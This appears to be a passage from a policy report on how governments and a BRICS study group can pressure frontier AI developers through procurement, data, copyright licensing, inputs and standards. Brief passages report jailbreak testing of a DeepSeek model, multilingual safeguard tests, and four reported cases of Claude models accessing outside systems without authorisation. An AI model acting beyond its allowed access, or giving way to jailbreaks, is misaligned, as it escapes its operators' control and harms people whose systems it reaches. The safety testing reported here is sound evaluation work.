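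The Telematics between Administrations Committee, a group of officials from EU member states, took up the problem. It oversaw a programme for exchanging data between administrations and had no power over software companies. *EU talks with Sun and MS about standards* (Heald, 2004) reproduces an official notice of a meeting where about 25 representatives of member states and countries about to join the EU questioned Sun and Microsoft.

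In May 2004 the committee approved a short list of recommendations, reprinted in *Open document formats* (Udell, 2004). The committee asked Microsoft to commit to publishing its formats and giving everyone fair access to them, and to consider submitting them to an international standards body. It asked the OpenDocument group to consider standardisation too. It also advised public bodies that could use only one editable format to choose one that had been adopted as a standard. This advice was the closest the committee came to threatening Microsoft, whose formats did not yet qualify.

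That November the committee said that Microsoft, Sun and IBM had all responded positively, according to Cover Pages (2004), a news archive on XML. IBM (2004) wrote that public administrations, as major purchasers, could help build demand for open formats. IBM stood to gain, since open formats would make it easier to sell alternatives to Office. Taft (2004) reported in *Microsoft, Rivals Spar on XML* that Microsoft's rivals also rejected its claim that its format was already open.

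A year later Microsoft sent its new format, Office Open XML, to the standards body Ecma. The timing helps in weighing the possible causes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2003 | Microsoft publishes its existing XML formats, in an announcement with the Danish government |
| March 2004 | The European Commission fines Microsoft €497 million for abusing its market power |
| May 2004 | The committee makes its recommendations |
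| September 2005 | Massachusetts adopts a policy that would exclude Microsoft's formats from 2007 |
| November 2005 | Microsoft announces that it will submit Office Open XML to Ecma |
| May 2006 | OpenDocument wins approval as an ISO standard |
| December 2006 | Ecma adopts Office Open XML |
| January 2008 | The Commission opens an investigation that covers Office Open XML |
| April 2008 | Office Open XML wins approval as an ISO standard |

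The committee can reasonably claim some influence, because it asked for a specific step that Microsoft had not yet taken, and Microsoft took it. But Microsoft had begun to open its formats before the committee asked. The Massachusetts policy, which came only two months before the announcement, threatened Microsoft's sales much more directly than the committee's request did. OpenDocument was also about to become an international standard, which would have given every government a simple reason to prefer it.

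The effect of antitrust action is harder to assess. The 2004 decision concerned server software and a media player, so it did not require Microsoft to open Office documents. It probably made the company more careful about appearing to lock out competitors in Europe. The 2008 investigation came too late to explain the submission to Ecma, though it may have encouraged Microsoft to make its format work better with other software.

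The committee therefore probably made the change happen somewhat sooner or made it somewhat more likely, but its recommendation alone probably would not have been enough. Microsoft made the new format the default in Office 2007 worldwide, a level 4 change.

Microsoft met the request but kept the customers, so the request had less effect on the governments' real problem. Joinup's *Complex singularity vs openess* (2014), an article on a European Commission site, describes continuing disputes about whether the standard was independent of Microsoft and whether other programs could implement it. In a European Commission (2011) survey of EU institutions, 84% of respondents said they mostly used older Office formats, and 68% expected Office Open XML to prevail.

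Office Open XML's new status as an ISO standard also helped Microsoft defend its sales. The Government Digital Service's *Setting open standards for government documents* (2013) explains that the UK government began reviewing document formats because officials felt locked into particular technologies. Microsoft replied that the government should include Office Open XML because it was an ISO standard and the most widely used one. The UK still chose OpenDocument for editable files in 2014. A study group that asks an AI company to adopt a recognised standard should consider whether the company could comply while leaving its customers just as dependent on it.

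### One assessment for many buyers

Few governments can test a frontier model properly. In other fields, many governments rely on one assessment, and companies go through it because they would otherwise lose sales.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as operating systems and firewalls. A company pays a licensed laboratory to test its product against written security requirements. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which about thirty governments have agreed to recognise. The United States requires these evaluations for many commercial products in its national security systems, which gives foreign companies a strong reason to pay for testing.

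A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Microsoft kept fixing serious flaws in Windows 2000 for years after it was certified in 2002. Governments are also cautious about relying on one another, and in 2014 they limited automatic recognition mostly to basic evaluations and to tests against jointly written requirements. India issues certificates under the arrangement, but China, Russia and Brazil do not belong to it.

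The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses medicines through a voluntary programme called prequalification, which it extended to HIV drugs in 2001 and later to drugs for other diseases. Manufacturers apply and submit their data. Experts, many of them from national regulators, review the data and inspect the factory, and WHO publishes a list of products that pass. UN agencies and large donors use the list to decide what to buy, so a manufacturer whose product is not on it can lose access to very large orders.

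In 2004 WHO removed several HIV drugs made by the Indian companies Cipla and Ranbaxy from the list, after inspectors found problems at laboratories that had tested them. Ranbaxy then withdrew all its HIV drugs from the list and had them tested again. WHO had caused Ranbaxy to repeat its testing even though it had no power to punish the company. For an AI developer, repeating its testing would be a level 5 change.

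WHO had more influence in this case than a study group could expect from publishing test results, because buyers with a lot of money had already agreed to follow its list. A list of tested AI models from BRICS or any other group would matter to companies only if members refused to buy models that were not on it. The list would also need a way to handle updates. A pill should stay the same for years, but developers change their models every few months and sometimes change the safeguards around them without announcing it.

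### How much is government business worth?

Governments in rich countries spend roughly 13% of GDP on purchases, but most of it goes on things like roads, medicines and weapons. The UK public sector reportedly spent £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) with Microsoft in the 2024–25 financial year, which is less than 1% of Microsoft's revenue of $282 billion. The UK is one of Microsoft's larger foreign government customers, so most members of a study group would account for a smaller share.

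Developers that sell mainly AI depend even less on any one foreign government. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Even if the department had spent all of it in one year, that would have been about 1.5% of OpenAI's revenue of roughly $13 billion. Anthropic had a similar contract and risked losing it in February 2026, when it refused the department's demand to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Since Anthropic's own government couldn't get that change through its contract, a foreign health ministry is unlikely to get a comparable one through its purchases.

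However, government customers are worth more to AI companies than the revenue they bring in. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 each for a year. It presumably expected officials to get used to the product, and other customers to trust a supplier that the government had chosen. A government outside the US can offer some of the same benefits, particularly if banks and hospitals follow its choices.

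A government's threat to leave a supplier is weaker when switching is expensive and slow. Munich moved about 15,000 computers from Windows to Linux, a free operating system, over roughly a decade, then voted in 2017 to go back, at an estimated cost of €50 million for the new Windows computers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has had a better experience so far. It expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees by replacing Microsoft's office software, with a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026. The move still took years of preparation, and a ministry that has built its procedures around one company's AI agents could face a similar task.

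Governments also have few alternatives for cloud services. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market, and all European providers together about 15%. Those three companies also sell access to other developers' frontier models. A ministry that replaces OpenAI's model with Anthropic's may still pay the same cloud provider, so threatening to switch models would put little pressure on that provider.

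### Do Chinese open-weight models improve the alternatives?

The leading open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed models by months, which matters little for tasks such as summarising letters or translating forms. They are also cheap. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it charged about $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) generated, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A government can also download such a model and run it on its own machines.

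This gives buyers a better alternative, which makes a threat to leave more credible. Singapore's national AI programme has shown that public bodies will switch. In November 2025 it released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen, after using Meta's Llama for earlier versions. It is more likely to have switched for performance in local languages than to put pressure on Meta.

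A government that switches to a Chinese model depends more on China if it uses the developer's app than if it runs the model itself. DeepSeek's app sends officials' data to servers in China. Japan warned its ministries about this in February 2025, and its guideline requires them to take advice from the national cybersecurity office even when the service is free. Running a downloaded model on servers in the government's own country avoids this problem, but the best chips for doing so are mostly American and subject to American export controls.

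Downloaded models can also have weaker safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The center has an obvious interest in American products, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It may not apply to newer Chinese models. Buyers can add their own filters, but this takes skill and money.

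A government that downloads a free model also has no contract with the developer. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own computers has no payment to withhold from Alibaba and no right to the company's help after an incident. Alibaba can also keep its next model closed, as it did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. Open-weight models therefore give governments more leverage over American companies, but very little over the Chinese companies that make them.

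### Microsoft's promises to European customers

On 30 April 2025 Microsoft promised to expand its European data centres by 40% over two years and to put their operation under a board of European nationals. It also offered European national governments and the European Commission a legally binding promise to fight in court any government order to stop its cloud services in Europe. It would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland so that European partners could keep services running if it lost.

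Pressure from buyers is a plausible explanation for Microsoft's commitments. European officials had begun to worry that the US government could use American cloud companies against them, and some public bodies were already planning to leave. Microsoft also faced possible new European rules and growing interest in local competitors, so it had several reasons to reassure its customers. No study group appears to have asked for the commitments.

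The leverage governments gain from their purchases has an important limit, because a contract with a European ministry does not release Microsoft from American law. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that it would never hand French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's agreement.

The commitments changed services and contract terms in Europe, at level 3, but did not change how AI models are trained or tested. Some related changes have reached countries outside Europe. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would offer to process data from its Copilot assistant within fifteen countries, including India, South Africa and the UAE. The promise to fight a shutdown order covered only European governments, and others that want it will have to negotiate.

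## Can governments use access to data and other inputs as leverage?

Access to data gives governments some leverage over frontier AI companies, but only when the companies can't easily get that data, or a substitute for it, elsewhere. Most training data is easy to get or replace. A few outside governments control physical inputs that the companies need much more, such as memory chips, but withholding these inputs would hurt those governments' own industries.

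People use "data access" for three different things:

- **Training data.** A company wants a country's text, recordings or records to train a model. The government can refuse to release what it holds, or require a licence for what others own.
- **Transfers abroad.** A company wants to move its users' data to servers in another country. The government can forbid this or attach conditions.
- **Company data.** A regulator wants information that the company holds, such as test results or incident logs. The government has nothing to withhold here, so it needs a law or a contract that lets it demand the information.

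### Why is most training data a weak lever?

Developers already have most of the data they need. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the data needed for frontier AI is public. The expensive part is expert labelling, which companies usually pay for themselves, and they own the results.

An Indian government committee took a similar view of web data in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade. It noted that organisations such as Common Crawl had already copied much of the internet into datasets, which developers could use instead of negotiating with owners. If Kenya closed its public websites, it would withhold only new pages, and Kenyans would lose access to them too.

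Even private data is worth no more to a company than the cost of the cheapest good substitute. Suppose a South African newspaper archive would add $40 million to the profits of Halden AI, the invented Seattle company, but Halden could get the same benefit by paying Zulu speakers $15 million to write and correct examples. Halden would then refuse to pay more than $15 million for the archive, or to accept any condition on its behaviour that would cost it more than that.

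### Which data is harder to replace?

National health systems hold some of the data best suited for use as leverage. They may have decades of linked records of diagnoses, prescriptions and outcomes, which companies cannot copy from the web.

Israel used such data in a bargain with the drug company Pfizer. In January 2021 its health ministry agreed to send Pfizer weekly figures on infections, hospital admissions, deaths and vaccinations, broken down by age group, but no data that identified patients. Both sides would use the figures to study whether mass vaccination produced herd immunity. The agreement, which the ministry later published with some passages removed, tied the study's success to Pfizer delivering vaccines quickly enough. By early March more than half of Israelis had received a first dose.

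Besides the data, price probably helped Israel get quick deliveries, since it reportedly paid more per dose than the EU. But few other countries had a small population with digital records, almost all of it enrolled in four health funds. Israel also supplied the figures weekly, so it could have stopped if the vaccines had not arrived.

A government that hands an AI company a full copy of its records loses that option. It would do better to let the company train or test models inside a secure system under government control. India may be moving in this direction. In October 2026 its IT ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training while protecting privacy, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026).

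Data in languages with little online text may be another source of leverage. In March 2023 OpenAI announced a partnership with the government of Iceland, in which about forty volunteers wrote questions in Icelandic and rated or corrected GPT-4's answers. OpenAI used their work in training. A country of fewer than 400,000 people had influenced how a frontier company trained a model, a narrow example of level 5 on the scale of influence. But Iceland offered its help for free, and neither side published a binding target for the model's performance in Icelandic. Languages that are scarce online often have few paying users, so a company may not mind much if a government withholds data in them.

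Owners of private archives have more to sell. In *Broadcasters push back on DPIIT AI Copyright proposal, warn of market disruption* (Fazal, 2026), Indian broadcasters said that developers increasingly buy licences to reduce legal risk and to get good material that isn't freely available online, though the broadcasters have an interest in making this market look strong. Companies own most of these archives, so a government can use them as leverage only if it owns a broadcaster or changes the law.

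Users also produce new data every day, and a company needs continued permission to use it. Brazil used this dependence when it issued an order that briefly stopped Meta from training on Brazilians' posts. A regulator can make such an order without owning any data, though it can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

### Can governments keep users' data at home?

Data localisation rules require companies to store certain data in the country where they collect it. India's central bank imposed one on payment companies in 2018. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers for not complying, and it lifted the ban eleven months later, once it was satisfied that Mastercard had complied. Russia made a similar demand of LinkedIn and blocked the site in 2016 after the company did not comply. LinkedIn accepted the loss of the Russian market, which mattered much less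 to it than India did to Mastercard.

AI companies have adapted fairly readily. In 2025 OpenAI began offering business customers data storage in India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, as well as Europe. This is a level 3 change and does not alter the model. Local storage, like a local subsidiary, still puts something within a local court's jurisdiction. It can also help an authoritarian government read its citizens' conversations.

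According to The Mainstream's *Global tech alliance urges India to amend copyright and data laws*, BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, asked India to lift limits on cross-border data transfers and open up valuable government datasets. India could grant either request in exchange for something it wants, such as tests in Indian languages. No government appears to have publicly offered a frontier developer such a trade.

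### What can regulators demand from companies?

A regulator with the right powers can demand test results, incident reports and information about training data, as the EU's AI Office has begun to do. This is level 2 influence, but what the regulator learns may give it grounds to ask for more.

Requests for users' conversations are harder to enforce. US law generally bars communications and storage providers from giving the content of users' messages directly to foreign governments, except those with a special agreement with the United States, such as the UK and Australia. This ban may well cover chatbot conversations. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A study group would therefore do better to recommend that members ask for error rates and incident counts, which raise fewer legal problems and are easier to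 share.

### India's proposed licence for AI training

India has proposed a way to charge for training data. It is probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to set up such payments, according to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025). Under the plan that the DPIIT committee put forward in December 2025:

1. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse.
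2. A committee appointed by the government would set a rate, as a percentage of a developer's gross global revenue from the AI system. It would review the rate every three years, and companies could challenge it in court.
3. Once a developer began to earn money from the system, it would pay a single non-profit body each year.
4. The developer would file a summary of the kinds of data it had used and where they came from. The body would use this to divide the money between text, music, film and other types of work.
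5. Organisations for each type of work would pay the owners who had registered.

Developers would also owe payment on systems they have already trained and are selling. The committee chose a flat percentage because nobody can reliably measure how much one article or song contributes to a large model. It did not propose a figure, but it cited an Indian case in which radio stations had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue.

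The choice of global revenue matters a great deal. Suppose Halden earns $20 billion worldwide, including $500 million in India, where it makes a profit of $100 million. At 2% of global revenue it would owe $400 million a year, four times its Indian profit. At 2% of Indian revenue it would owe $10 million. If Halden could escape the fee by leaving India, it would stay only if:

*rate × global revenue < profit from India*

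In this example, the highest rate that Halden would tolerate is 0.5%.

The plan is not law. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, described it as "a discussion paper to encourage debate, and not a rule" in Mint's *India bats for AI copyright regulation, as Big Tech raise key concerns*. By October 2026 the committee had fallen silent and had not published a second paper promised for February, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Three law professors wrote to the department in July that they understood it was close to finalising a copyright amendment. BananaIP's *Copyright Act Amendment* notes that the department had not confirmed this or published a bill, so it's unclear whether any amendment would include the licence.

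The legal case for payment weakened on 24 July 2026, when the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court provisionally treated training on ANI's articles as fair dealing, an exception to copyright. The judge thought that developers could not afford licences from many sources. That concern applies less to the government's plan, which would replace many licences with one.

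ANI has appealed, and the ruling does not decide the case. If it stands, India could not present the fee as the price of avoiding infringement, so Parliament would need to create a separate duty to pay. Scaria, one of the three professors, argues that the plan would amount to a tax on AI developers, and that an explicit tax could benefit people beyond large copyright owners.

### What do the companies object to?

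The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, makes the fullest industry objection in its *Response to Working Paper* (2026). It objects to charging for past training and compares the fee to a digital services tax aimed at American companies. It also asks why Indian copyright owners should receive a share of what a developer earns in countries where Indian copyright law does not apply. This last objection is strong because the formula does not account for how much Indian material a model used.

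CCIA warned that developers might exclude Indian data or limit their services in India. Excluding the data would be difficult, because Indian writing appears all over the web, often in English and on foreign sites. A model that performed worse on Indian topics would also sell less well in India. The threat to limit services is more credible if the fee exceeds a company's profit in India.

Several critics would prefer an exception that allows training without payment. *India* (2025), from the software association BSA, asks the committee for one. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry body, dissented from the committee's majority and proposed an exception that owners could opt out of. Broadcasters also object, but because they want to keep the right to refuse and to negotiate their own prices.

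Another problem, according to the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation's *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, is that Indian copyright law applies only within India, so a developer could avoid the licence by training abroad and still sell to Indians. The High Court has since provisionally found that it could hear ANI's case because OpenAI's access to the articles began in India, according to Legal 500's *Can A Publisher Say No To AI?* (2026). This finding makes the problem less serious, but it doesn't settle how far outside India a new licence could apply.

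Under the plan, India would also give up the threat to withhold data, because every developer with lawful access would have a right to train on it. India could have made that right conditional on developers testing their models in Hindi or Tamil, but the committee asked only for payment, lawful access and a data summary. The summary would be a level 2 disclosure. The payment would move money from developers to copyright owners but would not necessarily change any model.

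### Could several countries set one tariff?

The BRICS leaders called for fair payment for training content in July 2025. Digital Watch's *BRICS calls for AI data regulations amid challenges with de-dollarisation* links the demand to frustration with technology giants. India's plan is much more specific and identifies who would pay, who would collect and what revenue would count. But BRICS did not start this work, as India had set up its committee in April, before the summit. The committee's chapter on foreign law covers the United States, Japan, the UK, the EU and Singapore, none of which belongs to BRICS.

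If ten countries each copied India's formula and charged 2% of global revenue, Halden would pay 20% of its revenue, or $4 billion a year. CCIA warned of this cumulative effect. If each country instead charged 2% of what Halden earned from its own residents, the total would never exceed 2% of Halden's revenue. Tying the fee to local sales would also remove the incentive to move training abroad.

Alternatively, the countries could collect one global fee and divide it, but they would have to agree on how much each country's works had contributed. India's committee couldn't find a reliable way to measure the contribution of individual works, and governments would have a stronger motive to argue about it.

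A study group could draft the common parts, such as a definition of AI revenue and a form for the data summary. Brazil is a plausible partner, because the AI bill that its Senate passed in December 2024 would require payment for training content. The EU might be another, because a study for the European Parliament, which India's committee cites, recommended a similar compulsory licence. Within BRICS, China would have to charge its own developers, and the UAE might fear losing AI investment. A tariff shared by a few willing countries is therefore more likely than one that all BRICS members adopt.

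### Who controls the physical inputs?

AI companies can replace most text more easily than they can replace advanced chips. The table shows the main holders of these inputs outside the United States and whether they belong to BRICS or the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI).

| Input | Main holders | Group | Cost to the holder of withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | Netherlands, Japan | GPAI | Lost exports; customers look for other suppliers |
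| Manufacture of advanced chips | Taiwan | Neither | Damage to its largest industry and its security ties |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | South Korea | GPAI | Lost sales in its main export industry |
| Refined rare earths and gallium | China | BRICS | Lost exports; rivals open new mines and refineries |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Many countries, including the UAE, Norway and Malaysia | Mixed | Lost investment, often to a neighbour |

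The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. These two countries and Japan all belong to GPAI, but so does the United States, which would be very unlikely to approve a plan to pressure its own companies. Among BRICS members, China has the clearest control over a scarce input.

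Governments would also find it hard to use these inputs against a single developer. ASML sells machines to chip manufacturers, which supply chip designers, which supply cloud companies. If the Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to make Halden test its models, it would disrupt several other companies first, and existing factories would keep making chips in the meantime. South Korea could act faster by restricting memory exports, but semiconductors made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025.

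Restricting access to inputs can backfire. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. Korean companies found other suppliers and their government paid to develop local ones, while Japanese producers lost sales. Japan lifted the last of the restrictions in 2023.

China had more success in October 2025, when it announced broad controls on rare earths and then suspended them for a year as part of a truce with the United States. It acted alone, and it sought concessions from the American government rather than changes to how companies train their models.

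More countries can offer electricity and land, and they can set conditions before construction begins. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It later invited bids from companies that met strict energy-efficiency standards, and in 2023 it chose four, including Microsoft. A lot of construction went across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Singapore and Malaysia could have demanded more together, but Malaysia wanted the investment. Singapore's conditions also concerned buildings and energy use, so companies could meet them without changing their models.

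Abecassis and colleagues suggest that middle-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and specialised data to build their own frontier models. This would give them a better fallback in negotiations, but it would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, compared with 5% for the EU, and accept that the partners would probably need to invest far more to keep up.

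## Can technical standards change how companies build AI?

Technical standards have changed how AI companies manage and document their work, but there is little evidence yet that any standard has changed how a company trains, tests or releases a frontier model. Governments can vote on these standards in several international bodies, but they need technical experts to write them, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies. Three of those companies are now planning a standards body of their own.

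A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Most are voluntary when they first appear.

### From proposal to publication

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages the AI it develops or uses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, wrote the text. Countries take part through national bodies, such as the Bureau of Indian Standards.

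A standard like this normally goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body usually makes it. Work begins if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and at least five of them promise to supply experts.
2. **Drafting.** The experts write the text in a working group. National bodies nominate them, but they speak for themselves.
3. **Comments.** National bodies ask for changes until no important objection remains.
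4. **National vote.** Countries outside the committee can vote too. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication**, sometimes after a second vote.

The BRICS AI Study Group has no formal role in this procedure, but the Bureau of Indian Standards could propose a text the group had drafted, and other members could promise experts to work on it. BRICS countries could also block a standard they disliked. If 40 countries voted, eleven votes against would be 27.5%, just over the limit. To pass a standard, they would need the support of many more countries, and they would first have to agree among themselves.

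ISO aims to finish a standard within about three years. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the slowness of ordinary standard-setting as a main reason for looking for alternatives, since developers update their models almost weekly. A standard for testing 2023 chatbots would be of little use for the AI agents of 2026. Drafters therefore tend to write about company procedures, which go out of date more slowly.

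### How a voluntary text gains force

A legislature can refer to a standard in a law. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, so following the standard is the easiest way to comply. Texas gives companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

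Buyers can also write a standard into their contracts. A South African bank, for example, could require Halden AI, the hypothetical Seattle company, to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or risk losing the bank's business.

Insurers can have a similar effect by charging more or refusing cover when a customer ignores a standard. American insurers helped finance Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because they had to pay for fires caused by faulty wiring. Insurers know much less about losses from frontier AI, and a company as rich as Google can bear many of its own losses.

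### The World Trade Organization rule

Trade law also favours international standards. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that sets mandatory requirements for a product must base them on relevant international standards if these exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from the standards if they would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or national security. Developing countries have some extra freedom.

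Peru used this rule against the EU in 2002. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters, while a voluntary international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier, such as "Peruvian sardines". Peru had far less economic power than the EU, but it won, and the EU changed its regulation.

Governments with stricter rules could face trade complaints, as the EU did in the sardines case. Suppose Brazil requires a demanding safety test for AI products and ISO has published an easier one. The United States could complain that Brazil had ignored the international standard. Under the sardines ruling, the United States would have to show that the easier test was good enough for Brazil's purpose, but the threat of a dispute might still discourage Brazil. Companies that help write a weak international standard may therefore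 gain protection from stronger national rules.

It's unclear how far the rule covers frontier AI. The agreement applies to goods, but access to a model over the internet is probably a service, and the obligation to use international standards is looser for services. The agreement also excludes the specifications that governments set for their own purchases. And the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall by appealing.

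A standard that BRICS wrote alone would almost certainly not count as an international standard under WTO rules. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a dispute over tuna labels that an international standards body must be open to all WTO members. An agreement that new countries could join only by invitation did not qualify, and BRICS also admits members by invitation. A study group that wants its work to count in trade law would do better to take it to ISO or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency.

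### Where can BRICS members vote?

The ITU also calls its standards-drafting committees study groups, but these have formal procedures for adopting texts. The European committee for AI, JTC 21, belongs to two regional standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC.

| Venue | Who votes | BRICS votes | How companies take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National standards bodies | China, India and Russia vote throughout; other members can vote on final drafts | Employees draft texts as national experts |
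| ITU study groups | Governments have the final say on policy matters | All members | Companies pay to join and can propose and draft texts |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National bodies from European countries | None | Employees draft texts as national experts |

The ITU is the easiest venue for the BRICS group because communications ministers already oversee the group, and their ministries usually represent their countries at the ITU. At ISO, separate standards bodies hold the votes. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition, and that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the agency's standards as policy. But working through the ITU would mainly influence rules in developing countries. American developers have less reason to follow an ITU standard unless one of their larger markets enforces it.

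European standards have the most direct legal effect, and no BRICS country has a vote on them. The European Commission requested them in 2023 for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. They therefore don't set the duties of frontier developers, who can use the Code of Practice instead. BRICS members could influence the standards indirectly, because European committees often adopt ISO texts. However, one such committee, JTC 21, decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the EU AI Act's quality management requirements and began writing its own standard.

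A large country can also try to impose a national standard. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices must use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, instead of the usual Wi-Fi security. The United States objected, China shelved the requirement in 2004, and ISO members rejected WAPI as an international standard in 2006. Chinese regulators later approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI, and Apple added it to iPhones for China. After losing the ISO vote, China had achieved a level 3 change in one market by controlling access to it.

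### How many of the drafters work for companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying and is critical of corporate influence, identified 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and only about a tenth came from civil society. Some of the consultants may have been working for clients other than AI companies. ISO does not publish a comparable list for SC 42, so outsiders can't calculate what share of its members work for companies.

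Companies can pay an engineer to spend years on drafts and travel to meetings, which many governments and universities can't afford. A country may therefore have a vote on a finished text but little say in what it contains.

Some countries are trying to build the necessary expertise. In October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa, an AI organisation, launched a centre to train auditors and other specialists, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*. They also propose a laboratory that would assess AI systems against international standards and take account of African languages and conditions. The laboratory might offer certification later, once it has reliable methods and qualified staff. A study group would probably gain more influence by paying for several such centres to send experts to SC 42 than by issuing another declaration.

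### What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate prove?

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, and assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people. It then chooses from 38 controls, on topics such as data quality and incident reporting, and must justify any it leaves out. It must also keep records, audit itself and correct the faults it finds.

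To get certified, a company hires a certification firm, because ISO does not issue certificates itself. The firm examines documents and interviews staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a check each year, and covers only the activities or services it names. Amazon's cloud business obtained one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their AI services.

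The certificate is weak evidence of what a model can do because the company sets most of its own targets. Suppose Halden decides that its model must refuse 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks. The auditor checks that Halden ran the test, recorded the result and dealt with any failure. Halden could have chosen 60% and still passed if it had assessed the risk and its managers had approved the figure. The standard sets no minimum score and doesn't require the auditor to test the model.

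Since obtaining its certificate, Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models accessing outside systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This does not necessarily mean the auditors made a mistake, because a company can have sound procedures for finding and reporting faults and still build a model that does something its staff did not expect.

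There is still a reasonable case for assessing companies. Ball argues that regulators should focus on the firm because any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date, and because a firm's security and internal uses of AI matter as well as the models it sells. A management standard suits this approach, but buyers would learn more from it if it also required companies to run certain tests and publish the results.

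Laws on age checks show how a standard can include a minimum score. New York will require each age-checking method that a social media platform offers to reach a minimum accuracy, and at least one to meet a stricter requirement. Biometric Update's *New York age assurance certifications signal shift from rules to results* reports that eight vendors have met the accuracy requirements, months before the law takes effect in January 2027. Testers can check a person's age against a birth certificate, but they have no equally simple way to check whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and the model's score may depend on how hard the testers try.

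### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compares methods for testing AI and has no power over its members or any developer. Governments founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and renamed it in December 2025. The UK coordinates the network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, none of which belongs to BRICS.

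In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in their methods could change the results. A minimum score in any future standard would mean little if two laboratories got different scores for the same model.

Singapore led a second exercise, published in June 2025, on models from Mistral and Google. Testers wrote requests in ten languages, including Farsi, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, to see whether the models would help with crimes or reveal private information. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. An AI model graded many of the answers, but human speakers still had to catch its mistakes. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. The results depended partly on the settings the testers chose, such as how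 long an agent could keep working.

No developer has publicly attributed a change in its models or testing to these exercises. The network ran them to improve testing methods, and the first two used models that were already available to download, so the results could not have delayed a release. By contrast, the UK institute's own work with developers has led to fixes.

The network's results could still end up in an ISO standard, and a BRICS group could easily repeat its language tests in Hindi, Portuguese or Amharic. Agreeing on strict limits would be harder. The network's American centre will guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, according to its parent department.

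### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September 2026 that the three had been discussing a joint body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

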